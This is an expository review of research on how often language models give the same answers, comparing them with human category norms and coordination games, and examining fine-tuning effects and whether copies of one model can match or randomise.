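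Of the 25 models in which Parikh could turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers when they reasoned first. The average score was 1.54 bits with reasoning and 2.10 without. Scores also fell over successive releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen, but rose again in several recent Claude models.

### The same categories put to people

To compare the models with people, Parikh used category norms, which record what people name when asked for members of a category. James Van Overschelde and two other psychologists published these norms in 2004, updating a set from 1969. American undergraduates listed as many members of each category as they could. Parikh compared only the first item on each person's list with the models' answers, in the 20 categories that both studies covered.

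| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the commonest answer (20 categories) | 69% | 36% |
| Average number of answers with more than 5% each (20 categories) | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Average share of the commonest answer, one vote per model (14 categories) | 75% | 34% |
| Effective number of answers, one vote per model (14 categories) | 2.2 | 8.9 |

The effective number is roughly how many equally popular answers would produce the same variety. The last two rows count only each model's most frequent answer, because each person gave only one. These rows cover the 14 categories for which full human results were available.

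The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. Oak was the first tree on 31% of the students' lists, so two students would have matched on a tree at most 31% of the time, compared with at least 90% for two answers from the models. The models also rarely gave some answers that were common among students. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of the students, but it appeared only 3 times in 828 answers from models. Still, 92% of the models' votes went to something that at least one student had listed first.

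The first item on a list may not be comparable with a single answer. A student listing ten trees can start with whichever comes to mind, while someone naming only one might look for a more typical tree or a more interesting one, so single answers could be either more or less concentrated than first items. However, the pickers in *The Nature of Salience* gave just one answer, and their answers were also much less concentrated than the models'. Only 35% named a rose and 39% named blue, compared with 92% and 81% of the models' answers. Even among the people in that study who were trying to match, only 67% chose rose. That study was done about thirty years earlier with different instructions, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that the listing procedure isn't the main reason for the gap.

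Wording also affects the answers. When Parikh asked for a gemstone, the models split among diamond, sapphire, ruby and emerald, but when he asked for "a precious stone", the phrase in the norms, 88% of answers were diamond. He used the norms' wording for six categories, including this one, with only 44 of the models. The 20 shared categories also have strong favourites, at least among models, so the difference between models and people might be smaller in other categories.

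The two exceptions were occupation and country. For occupation, the most common answer was about equally common in both groups. For country, two-thirds of the students named the United States first, so two students picked at random would match at least 44% of the time. Models named it twice in 820 answers and divided the rest among Japan, France, Canada and others, with no country getting more than 31%. The students shared a home country, much as the students in Norwich shared a city. The models had no equivalent, and on this question shared culture produced more agreement than shared training.

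In most categories, shared training led the models to agree much more than the students did, even though the students were a fairly uniform group. A wider range of people would probably have agreed even less.

### Comparing longer answers

Most requests to language models can't be answered in one word. Researchers have tried to measure agreement between longer answers by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two embeddings that point in exactly the same direction have a similarity of 1.

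*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 25 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests from real conversations. Answers from different models to the same request had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In the best-known example, models asked for a metaphor about time mostly compared it to a river, and a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings showed a smaller group of answers that compared it to a weaver.

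Two answers to the same request will look similar even if they express different ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by comparing such pairs, for example a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. Typical similarities were 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, a level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Jiang and colleagues describe the unrelated pairs as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline, but without a matched baseline it is hard to interpret a similarity of 0.71.

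The effect remains despite this criticism. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each answer compared time to, without using embeddings. A river appeared in 80% of 750 answers from 15 recent models, and in 90% of 2,150 answers from 43 models in the earlier project. The weaver appeared in only 3% of the older answers, so the models had one favourite idea and many rare ones rather than two main ideas. However, time was among the least varied of the twelve topics that the critics tested.

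Neither project compared the models with people answering the same requests. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, so they might have done it nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants, but didn't use it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Parikh's counts avoid the problem with embeddings and include a human comparison, so they are better evidence of convergence, though only for very short answers.

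### Models and readers choosing sentences

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared models with people on a longer task. The researchers used 120 web documents with 2,523 sets of highlights from a website where people highlight passages in articles for their own purposes. They work for the company that runs the site. They asked 18 models from 11 developers to rank every sentence in each document by importance, and kept the top fifth of each ranking. They cut the readers' highlights to the same number of sentences.

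Two people may choose the same sentences just because both favour the opening of an article. To correct for this, Nakayashiki and Watanabe calculated how much two sets would overlap if each chosen sentence were exchanged at random for one of similar length and position. Their measure is

agreement = (sentences in common − sentences expected in common) / sentences chosen.

In a typical document of 70 sentences, each model or reader chose 14. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 8.7 of their choices, and position and length accounted for 5.9 of those. Dividing the remaining 2.8 by 14 gives an agreement of 0.20. Two readers shared 4.1 choices, about 0.6 more than expected, for an agreement of 0.04.

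Those two models agreed more than most. The table gives the medians for different groups of pairs.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Median agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of models | 153 | 0.093 |
| Different developers | 143 | 0.089 |
| Developers in the same country | 94 | 0.090 |
| Developers in different countries | 59 | 0.095 |
| Two of the most capable models | 15 | 0.164 |
| Two small models | 15 | 0.041 |
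| Two human readers | – | 0.040 |

Models from different developers could also reach high agreement. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.259, compared with the highest figure of 0.289 for two Gemini models. Whether the developers were from the same country made hardly any difference. In Jackson and Xing's experiment, people in India and the United States coordinated better with their compatriots, but a developer's country is a poor guide to a model's training data, and models from different countries may have been trained on much of the same text. Nakayashiki and Watanabe couldn't check this, because none of the 18 models had published training data.

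Part of the difference between models and readers comes from the procedure. Models ranked their choices, so the researchers could keep the strongest ones. Readers only highlighted sentences, so when a reader marked too many, the researchers dropped some at random. When they cut the models' choices at random too, agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 fell by 40%, from 0.203 to 0.122. If a typical pair's agreement fell by the same proportion, it would drop from 0.093 to about 0.056, not far above the readers' 0.040.

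The models had also all received the same instruction, while the readers had none and were presumably highlighting for many different reasons. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe asked one model to predict what a reader would mark, instead of choosing what was important, its agreement with itself fell to 39% of the usual level, though this may be partly because it was worse at the second task. So the study is good evidence that capable models resemble one another, but weaker evidence that people given the same task would agree less.

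### Why models settle on the same answers

Word frequency alone doesn't explain how often the models agreed. Parikh tested this by looking up how often each answer appears in a large body of text. The models' favourite answer was also the most common word among the answers in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is more common than "carrot", but only 4 of 828 answers named it as a vegetable. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words the models gave. More common words did tend to be more popular answers, but if the models had chosen among the answers in proportion to their frequency, the favourite would have had an average share of 12% instead of 63%.

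A base model learns to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to instructions. Preference training then teaches it to favour better answers over worse ones, and a round of reinforcement learning follows. Some developers publish a copy of the model after each stage, so Parikh could ask three such series the same 96 questions. The table shows how often their answers matched the most common answers among the 105 models.

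| Stage | OLMo 3.1 32B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23% | 25% | 5% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 54% | 37% | 22% |
| After preference training | 58% | 43% | 19% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57% | 42% | 18% |

Supervised fine-tuning brought the largest change each time. Part of this change is just the model learning to answer, since a base model may continue "Name a tree" with another question. So Parikh also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to about six popular answers in each category. The base models ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning did not raise that figure, but it made the largest OLMo model assign more probability to the most common answer.

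Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tried to change a model's favourite answers during fine-tuning. They trained a base model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors on unrelated subjects. The model then tended to compare time to a river, although no example had done so. Adding one example that used a model's existing favourite made that answer much more dominant. Adding one that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect, and "river" still appeared in 48% of the answers. The sandwich comparison became common only when they added five to seven copies of that example.

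Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify a shared answer but can't introduce one. The last part is too strong, since seven examples in a thousand did introduce one. A safer conclusion is that fine-tuning strengthens a familiar answer much more easily than it teaches an unlikely one.

In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) found a similar pattern when they asked models to make random choices, such as picking a digit. They used 100 different lead-ins, from a playful drum roll to a formal calculation. The digits a base model chose most often depended on the lead-in. After supervised fine-tuning, the lead-in hardly mattered, and the model's choices resembled those the base model had made after one particular lead-in. This resemblance is less impressive than the disappearance of the differences, because the researchers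 were likely to find a fairly close match among 100 lead-ins. The choices of one family's base model could also predict those of another family's model after fine-tuning, which may help explain how separate developers arrive at the same defaults.

"Serendipity" fits the account less well. The larger OLMo base model never said it in 199 attempts, but after supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%. Parikh found the word in 395 of the 2.15 million training examples for that stage, including some in which an imaginary tool returned random words. Those examples are a plausible source, but the evidence is only a correlation, and later training stages reduced the word's share to 2%. The experiment doesn't explain why so many other models say it nearly half the time.

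Developers can evidently make a model less conventional by changing how they train it after the base model stage. Two DeepSeek models with the same base, V3-0324 and V3.2, scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits, and their favourite answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories.

### Sharing a second choice

Models that don't give the most common answer often agree on the next one. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of the answers were mustard. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. Asking for an unusual fruit produced more variety than asking for a fruit, but most of the models still gave the same few answers.

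This makes it harder to tell whether two models have anything special in common. If both tend to avoid ketchup, they will often agree on mustard even if they have no other connection. Once Parikh allowed for how often each model avoided the favourite and how far down the list of popular answers it usually went, none of the 5,460 pairs stood out. But two models have few chances to share a rare answer in 96 categories, so the test could easily miss a real connection.

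Models from the same family share some rare answers. For 56 of the 93 models that had relatives in the study, the closest match in unusual answers was a relative, compared with about 43 expected from the models' general habits alone. This similarity within families adds little to the large overlap among models in general.

### When a shared default is enough

Two models trying to name the same tree could do well by giving their usual answers. With gemstones, this would work only about 23% of the time. They would do better if both chose diamond, but its 30% share was barely ahead of sapphire's 27%. Among the models Parikh tested twice, the favourite changed from sapphire to diamond between July and the autumn, so a model could not safely assume it knew which was ahead.

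A model that is trying to match may also stop giving its usual answer, as people do when they change from 7 to 1. That change helps people match, but models asked to name a tree could match less often if they look for a distinctive answer, because one of them might then name something other than oak.

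## Language models in the Amsterdam and Nottingham games

Aharon and colleagues studied what language models do when they are trying to match. They gave the models the multiple-choice questions that people had answered in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with the same three tasks: pick, guess and coordinate.

The researchers tried more than 20 models, but their main analysis covers seven that anyone can download: three large versions of Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. Each model answered every question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders of the options. In the coordinate task, the prompt said that the model's partner was another language model. The researchers compared the models' answers with the original human answers.

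In the pick task, the seven models' pooled answers agreed more than people's did. In the coordinate task, they agreed about as much as people's on the Amsterdam questions and clearly less on the Nottingham ones. Models from a single family agreed more than the full pool did. The table gives the normalised coordination indices (NCIs) for two families.

| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
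| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Aharon and colleagues' table doesn't support their statement that people still outperform single model families on the Nottingham questions when guessing or coordinating. Llama did better than people at both tasks, and Qwen did better at guessing and was only 0.04 behind at coordinating. The statement may be true of the GPT-oss models, which the table leaves out.

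The instruction to match made much less difference to the models than to people. From picking to coordinating, the human index rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham. Llama's rose by 0.22 and 0.29, and Qwen's by 0.15 in both games. Most of the models' agreement was already present in the picking task.

### What the models' scores include

The coordination index excludes pairs of answers from the same person but includes pairs from the same model. In a pool of two Qwen models with 90 answers each, about half of all pairs come from the same model. If each model always gave one answer, and the two models' answers differed, the models would never match each other, but the pool would still score about 5 × 1/2 = 2.5 on a question with five options. That is more than Qwen scored in either city. Three Llama models that never matched one another could likewise score about 5 × 1/3 = 1.67.

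The Nottingham answers came from fifty different students, but the 180 single-family answers came from only two models, so they are more like the answers of two people who each took the test 90 times. The single-family scores therefore can't show how well one Llama model would match another. The pool of seven models is a better test of whether different models agree, because only about one pair of answers in seven comes from the same model. It is also the pool that people clearly outscored on the Nottingham questions.

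The order of the options causes a similar problem. Suppose every model in a pool saw the same three orders and always chose the first of five options. Two answers given under the same order would always match, and two given under different orders would match one time in five on average. Since a third of pairs share an order, the chance of a match would be

1/3 + 2/3 × 1/5 = 7/15, or 47%.

That is an NCI of about 2.3, close to the scores of Llama and Qwen. A new order for every answer would have lowered it to about 1. Aharon and colleagues don't report how often the models chose the first option across all the questions, but they say that order had a particularly strong influence.

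The main analysis also used Llama and Qwen versions from 2024, which much stronger models have since replaced. Aharon and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro as well, but in less detail. The scores are therefore better evidence of how models go wrong than of how well today's models would do.

### Florida, money and a prime number

One Nottingham question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to match mostly chose Florida. Their NCI was 2.88, which means that about 58% of pairs matched. The models nearly always chose whichever place was listed first.

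Aharon and colleagues attribute the human result to Florida's fame as a holiday destination. This fits the Nottingham players' choice of Paris over Calais among European cities. The models could also identify the odd one out. When the prompt recommended an option "entirely different from the others", they almost always chose Ontario, the only place on the list outside the United States. Like the students in San Diego who could tell that Tianjin was different, the models had the necessary knowledge but mostly didn't use it without a hint.

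In another question, the options were to win champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People trying to match overwhelmingly chose money, and their NCI was 4.33, which means 87% of pairs matched. Models trying to match most often chose chocolate, and their NCI was 2.71, or 54% of pairs matching. The models' NCI was slightly higher, at 2.80, when they were only picking and not trying to match.

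Models trained on so much human writing had almost certainly learned that people like money. They mostly picked money or chocolate, so they seem to have had two strong candidates. People also had several candidates when picking, and their NCI was only 1.46. But when they had to match someone, they could set aside their own taste for champagne and ask what nearly anybody would want. The models had the same information but did not settle on money. When the prompt recommended the most different option, they tended to choose "win nothing", the only option that isn't a prize. That rule works well if both players use it, but it would have worked badly for matching a student in Nottingham.

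The third example is a list of years: 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People who were guessing mostly chose 2000, which is popularly seen as the start of a new millennium and is the only year on the list that doesn't begin with 19. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime. Schelling had noticed that a mathematician might choose a meeting place that would never occur to most people, and 1979 is a focal point of that kind, which would work between two players who both checked the list for primes.

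Many people who were merely picking chose 1981. Aharon and colleagues suggest that they had local events in mind, though some of the students may have chosen it because they were born that year.

Bacharach's theory of frames was about players who fail to notice something, such as the scratch on a disc. These models had almost the opposite problem. They could describe the options in many ways, including some that few people would think of, but had little basis for predicting which description a partner would use. Learning from text gives a model the facts that make Florida, Ontario and 1979 stand out, but doesn't necessarily teach it which of those facts comes to mind first for a particular group of people.

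### Longer reasoning and a hint about local culture

GPT-oss has low, medium and high settings for how much it reasons before answering. More reasoning did not improve the models' scores and sometimes lowered them. Aharon and colleagues had expected it to help, because earlier research suggested that it helps people coordinate. At the higher settings, GPT-oss-120B often produced long arguments that ended in an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option.

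Models often justified this rule by saying that another language model would probably choose the first option too. This reasoning about the partner would have worked if both had the same list in the same order. But the prompt didn't mention that the order could differ, whereas the San Diego students knew this because they shuffled their own cards. Some of the models' failures may therefore be due more to the instructions than to a poor ability to coordinate. A fairer test would have included the shuffling in the prompt.

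A prompt about local culture did help. In the coordinate task, the model was told that it was from Nottingham (or Amsterdam), that its partner was a person from the same city, and to choose what people from there would like. Llama's NCI rose from 2.24 to 2.59 in Amsterdam and from 2.50 to 2.66 in Nottingham. Qwen's rose from 1.92 to 2.80 in Amsterdam and from 2.14 to 2.31 in Nottingham. On a question about times of the week, models had been divided between two answers, but with this prompt they nearly always chose Saturday night, as people had. Their NCI on that question was 4.74 out of 5.

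The experiment can't separate the effects of three changes in the prompt, which named a city, described the partner as human and specified what the model should base its choice on. The prompt also raised agreement when there was nobody to match. Qwen's NCI for picking in Amsterdam reached 2.98, higher than its score for coordinating with the same prompt. So the prompt may have worked mainly by giving every model the same thing to think about, rather than by making the models better at predicting a partner.

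It didn't help with the list of states, and combining it with long reasoning could make things worse. GPT-oss-120B then often chose 1978 from the list of years because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year, and red from a list of colours because it is the club's colour. These are facts about Nottingham, but a student there trying to match another would have done better choosing 2000 as the year.

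### People and a model in the same pool

A group of people and a group of models can each agree among themselves but not with each other. If everyone in Nottingham chose Paris and every model chose Berlin, both groups would score perfectly, but no person would match a model.

Aharon and colleagues tested this by pooling people's answers with GPT-oss-120B's and comparing the pool's NCI with that of people's answers alone. The table shows the change in NCI in the coordinate task under four prompts.

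| Prompt for the model | Amsterdam | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | −0.54 | −0.87 |
| Choose the option most different from the others | +0.01 | −1.04 |
| Look for unique, extreme or central options | −0.06 | −0.66 |
| Choose as a local person would | −0.09 | −0.49 |

With the standard instructions, the combined pool's NCI was 1.85 − 0.54 = 1.31 in Amsterdam and 2.18 − 0.87 = 1.31 in Nottingham. That doesn't sound disastrous, since random choice scores about 1. But the combined pool also includes pairs of people and pairs of answers from the model. If half the answers came from people, then

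combined NCI = ¼ × (two people) + ¼ × (model with itself) + ½ × (person with model).

The paper's tables don't give the model's own NCI, but it can't be much below 1, because matches are least frequent when every option is chosen equally often. Putting 1 into the equation gives the highest possible NCI for a person paired with the model, about 1.2 in Amsterdam and 1.03 in Nottingham. If the model's own NCI was 2, the figures would be 0.7 and 0.5. In either case, a person in Nottingham would have matched GPT-oss-120B about as often as they would have matched a partner who chose at random, or less often.

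These numbers are approximate because they come from samples of 50 answers. The test also put the model at a disadvantage. The standard instructions said its partner was another language model, while the people expected another person, so neither was trying to match the partner they got. With the prompt about local culture, which told the model that its partner was a person, the combined pool lost much less in Amsterdam but still lost 0.49 in Nottingham.

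Telling the model to choose the most different option removed the loss in Amsterdam but increased it in Nottingham. This fits Bardsley and colleagues' conclusion that only the Amsterdam players tended to look for the odd one out. To match people, a model therefore needs information about which rule they are using, since no single rule would have been right for both cities.

### Dividing discs and looking for lost hikers

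People and models did better together when the game suggested who should get what. Aharon and colleagues used a bargaining game in which two players have squares on a nine-by-nine board and must decide who gets each of several discs. If they assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value; otherwise, both lose a fifth of it. Dor Mizrahi and colleagues had already collected choices from 93 university students, and Aharon and colleagues paired these with choices by GPT-oss.

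Pairs of people earned a combined average of 51.5 points, while pairs of a person and GPT-oss-120B earned about 61 because they disagreed about fewer discs. The model played much like a program that gives each disc to the nearer player. The same rule helped people divide discs in the experiments by Isoni and colleagues, and neither player needed to know anything about the other's home town to use it.

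The smaller GPT-oss-20B earned 28.5 points, about as much as the larger model, but the person playing with it earned only 18.8, compared with 32.0 for the person playing with the larger model. As in the matching games, longer reasoning didn't help. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had earlier found that language models did well in games that reward self-interest and less well in games that require coordination. The bargaining results suggest that this weakness depends a good deal on whether the situation has an obvious rule.

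The third experiment used records of 65 missing hikers. A model was given a terrain map centred on the place where the search began, and had to predict the point where searchers would find the hiker. Aharon and colleagues compared an ordinary prompt with four that directed the model to consider landmarks and how people move through the landscape. Over all 65 cases, the best of the four reduced the average error by only 11 metres.

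It helped more in cases where the hiker had been near something prominent, such as a lake or a trail junction. GPT-5.5 put 36 cases in this group, and their average error fell from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. Gemini 3.1 Pro put only 19 cases in the group, and their error fell from 3,086 to 2,882 metres.

But the two models sorted the cases after seeing where the hiker was, which a search team doesn't know. A prompt that moves guesses towards landmarks will do better in cases chosen because the hiker was near one. If the error fell by 170 metres in 36 cases and by only 11 metres overall, it must have risen by almost 190 metres on average in the other 29. Aharon and colleagues warn against using the method in real searches. The task is also only loosely a coordination game, since a lost hiker may be trying to get home rather than to reach the place where rescuers will look first.

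### Shared habits or reasoning about the others

*Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a smaller test that used open-ended questions. It included five models among the strongest of their time: GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Each model responded to 75 short prompts, such as "An island", and earned a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer.

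GPT-5 scored 138 points, two models scored 128 each, and the other two scored 127 and 123. Each match gives a point to both models, so the total of 644 points comes from 322 matches. With ten pairs of models and 75 prompts, there were 750 chances to match, and the models matched 43% of the time.

All five models answered "7" when asked for a number between 1 and 10, and all five gave "pond" as a minor lake. Four named Springfield as a minor American town. When asked for an unusual phrase, four gave "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", the linguist Noam Chomsky's example of a grammatical sentence that makes no sense. They did worse with vaguer prompts. For "A rich man", one model answered "A poor man", another "If I were a Rich Man", and a third mentioned a camel and the eye of a needle. One reader thought the models had misunderstood the task. The author replied that the models' reasoning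 showed they had understood it, and that they gave odd answers when they could find no obvious one.

Another reader argued that the matches showed "shared bias, not mutual reasoning", meaning that the models had learned the same habits from similar text and weren't thinking about one another. The author disagreed and quoted Claude's reasoning about an island, in which Claude looked for an answer that other models would also choose and used the term "Schelling point", which was not in the instructions.

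That excerpt shows that Claude described the problem correctly, but not that this changed its answer. Claude might have named the same island if nobody had mentioned a game. The answer "7" is particularly weak evidence of reasoning about others, because people also favour 7 when they are just picking a number. As the author acknowledged, the test needed a baseline in which the models answered the same prompts without trying to match.

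In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour, to 16 models and 301 people in the United States. The tasks included simply picking an answer and trying to match someone else's. Models answered 50 times for each task, while each person did only one task. Two different models gave the same answer 37% of the time when picking and 53% of the time when trying to match. For people, the figures were 14% and 31%.

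Both sides of the LessWrong dispute were therefore partly right. Models matched more often when they had a reason to, but even without one they matched more than two-thirds as often. Without a reason to match, people did so much less often than models, and having one raised both rates by about the same number of percentage points.

Some of the models' favourite answers also changed when they were trying to match rather than picking. The number 1 rose from 5.8% of their answers to 78.8%, and the letter E, the most common in English text, rose from fifth place to half of all answers. Shared habits alone don't explain this, because models that only repeated their habits would have kept their old favourites.

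However, the matching prompt also ended by telling the models to "think thoroughly", and the picking prompt did not. Parikh had found that most models give more conventional answers when they reason first, so part of the rise from 37% to 53% may have come from longer thinking. Longer thinking seems unlikely to explain the whole change to the number 1, but a picking prompt with the same words would have settled this question.

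Different models matched each other more often than people did in this experiment, but the pool of seven models did worse than people on the Nottingham questions. The question format may partly explain the difference. Ballestero and colleagues used open questions partly because language models tend to favour options that come early in a list. Without a list, a model can't default to the first option and has to use something in the subject itself, such as the smallest number.

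Ballestero and colleagues also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify the reasoning behind the answers. In the matching task, it usually found strategic arguments about what others would consider obvious or which option was unique. These arguments were 68 percentage points more common than in the picking task, but a model's rate of agreement with itself was only 14 points higher.

In a further version, the prompt described each model's partner as "another person". The models then referred to a human partner more often in their reasoning, but their rate of agreement with themselves did not change significantly. Self-agreement can't show whether they would have matched people better, because a model could switch all its answers from one city to another and still agree with itself just as often. Ballestero and colleagues did not pair the models with people.

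## Copies of one model told to match, told to differ and allowed to watch each other

A language model writes by repeatedly calculating a probability for every possible next piece of text and drawing one at random. Copies of a model run on the same weights but don't share a conversation or a memory. If they receive the same input, they calculate the same probabilities, so only the random draw can make their answers differ. Suppose a model gives "oak" a probability of 95% and "elm" 5%. Two copies will then match 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time, even if neither considers the other.

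Thinking alike helps copies that have to match but hurts copies that have to divide work. Two copies that each look for the best task on a list will tend to choose the same one, and thinking harder may not lead them to different tasks. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, names charging slots, relay bandwidth and traffic priority as resources that AI agents typically compete for. If copies of one model drove all the electric cars in a town, they might all queue at the same charging station while others stood empty.

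### Forty copies asked for a number

In *The Same Dice*, an online experiment from November 2026, Artificial Wasteland asked seven questions of 320 new copies of one Claude model, split into eight groups of 40. No copy could see another's answers. The first group just answered the questions, the second tried to give the answer most of the others would give, and the other six tried to avoid the others' answers. The table shows how many copies in the first two groups gave each answer, along with the coordination index (CI).

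| Question | Just answering | CI | Trying to match | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number from 1 to 10 | 7 (40) | 1.00 | 7 (40) | 1.00 |
| A number from 1 to 100 | 37 (40) | 1.00 | 42 (37), 50 (3) | 0.86 |
| A letter | K (22), M (17), Q (1) | 0.47 | A (40) | 1.00 |
| A month | October (40) | 1.00 | January (40) | 1.00 |
| A city | Lisbon (39), Kyoto (1) | 0.95 | Paris (40) | 1.00 |
| Heads or tails | Heads (38) | 0.90 | Heads (40) | 1.00 |

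People agree much less when they are not trying to match. YouGov asked 2,241 adults in Great Britain to think of a random number from 1 to 10. A third chose 7, but a randomly chosen pair of respondents would have matched only about 17% of the time.

Trying to match helped most with letters, where the copies had two strong favourites. With numbers up to 100, it made matches slightly less common. All 40 copies would have matched if they had kept to 37, but they looked for a more obvious answer and didn't all choose the same one.

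One copy explained that it had chosen 7, 42 and Paris partly because they were "the answers this model most typically gives when asked cold". The copies that just answered said 7, 37 and Lisbon. The copy was wrong about two of the three answers, but nearly all the other copies trying to match made the same mistakes, so they still matched. Gilbert pointed out that false beliefs about each other could give both Sally and Joe good reason to press red. This works only if both players have the same false belief. A partner who knew the model's real habits would have said 37 and Lisbon, and would have matched almost none of the other copies on those two answers.

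The seventh question was a choice among twelve of the website's own projects. The copies that were trying to match all chose the first project on the list, a strategy that works only if every copy sees the list in the same order.

The results are striking, but they come from one model on one night. Claude instances ran the experiment and published it on a website they had built themselves. The instances did record their predictions before starting, and they published every answer.

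### When copies have to differ

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) measured how often copies make the same choice in a game where players do worse if they are predictable. One player chooses Top or Bottom and her opponent chooses Left or Right. In the simplest version, she gets $20 and he gets $10 if they choose Top and Left or Bottom and Right. Otherwise she gets $10 and he gets $20. In another version, Top and Left pays her $80, but his prizes stay the same.

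Suppose she chooses Top with probability p. Her opponent can expect 10p + 20(1 − p) from Left and 20p + 10(1 − p) from Right. These are equal only when p is 1/2, so in equilibrium she chooses Top half the time in both versions. Two players in her position who did this independently would make the same choice half the time.

Foster gave the game to six models, starting a new conversation each time, and calculated how often two replies to the same prompt agreed. Each copy played from the same position against an unnamed opponent, not against another copy. In one condition, the copies could ask for a random number between 0 and 1. The table shows how often two copies agreed when they had to choose Top or Bottom after reasoning.

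| Model | Equal prizes | Equal prizes, random number available | $80 prize | $80 prize, random number available | How often it asked for a number ($80 prize) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97% | 49% | 90% | 52% | 98% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 100% | 50% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97% | 52% | 95% | 52% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99% | 50% | 99% | 61% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94% | 50% | 98% | 66% | 38% |
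| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 50% | 99% | 98% | 1% |

(The figures also include versions with all the prizes ten and a hundred times larger, which made little difference.)

With equal prizes, the payoffs give no reason to prefer Top or Bottom, but the copies still agreed at least 94% of the time because they nearly always chose whichever action the prompt listed first. With the $80 prize, they agreed because nearly all of them chose Top. Different people would also usually agree in this second case. In an experiment that Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published in 2001, 96% of people chose Top with the same payoff ratios, so two of them would have agreed 92% of the time.

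When the models used random numbers, their agreement fell to chance. Gemma 4 hardly ever used them with the $80 prize. Foster read 16 of its replies from the condition without random numbers, and in all of them the model worked out the equilibrium correctly but then chose a single action. In one reply, it wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, and continued, "But since I have to pick one".

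This isn't necessarily a mistake for a single copy. The prompt described a one-time game and didn't tell the model to randomise. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, Top and Bottom also have the same average payoff. It becomes a problem when many copies play, because an opponent can learn from some of them how to beat the rest. Foster estimated that when the copies had no random numbers, such an opponent could earn between 16% and 56% more than in equilibrium, depending on the model.

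Developers can also make sampling more random by raising a setting called temperature, but this helped little. When Gemma 4 answered without reasoning, raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1.5 increased the average share of its less common choice from 1.5% to only 6.9%. In the game, 13% of its replies were unusable at a temperature of 2.

Foster also tested whether the models could follow a given probability. When told to choose an action with probability 2/3, five of the six models always chose it, and Nemotron chose it 99% of the time. With random numbers available, all six chose it between 65% and 70% of the time. Evidently, they could use a random number to make the choice but could not reliably produce one themselves.

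Many of the copies in Artificial Wasteland's experiment tried to pick a random number when they had to avoid the others' answers. The last column of the table gives the chance, calculated from the published counts, that two copies chose the same number from 1 to 100.

| What the copies had | Commonest answers | Different numbers given | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the instruction to differ | 60 (18 copies), 76 (5) | 14 | 22% |
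| A warning that their surroundings were shared | 58 (9), 86 (9), 61 (6) | 14 | About 12% |
| A private token | None more than twice | 32 | 1% |
| A name | None more than three times | 35 | About 1% |
| A shuffled list | None more than three times | 31 | 1–2% |
| Permission to use tools | None more than four times | 33 | 1–2% |
| Forty dice with a hundred sides | – | 33.1 on average | 1% |

When told only to differ, most copies found a session identifier in their surroundings and converted it into a number by hand. This method needed a different identifier for each copy, but they all had the same one, and 18 of them arrived at 60. The copies that knew their surroundings were shared avoided the obvious numbers, but many of them then chose 58 or 86. Similarly, models that avoided ketchup agreed on mustard.

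Copies with a private token spread out about as well as if they had rolled dice, and so did copies with different names, although nobody had told them to use the names. A copy can't tell from an identifier alone whether the others have it too, so it has to rely on whoever set the copies up to tell it.

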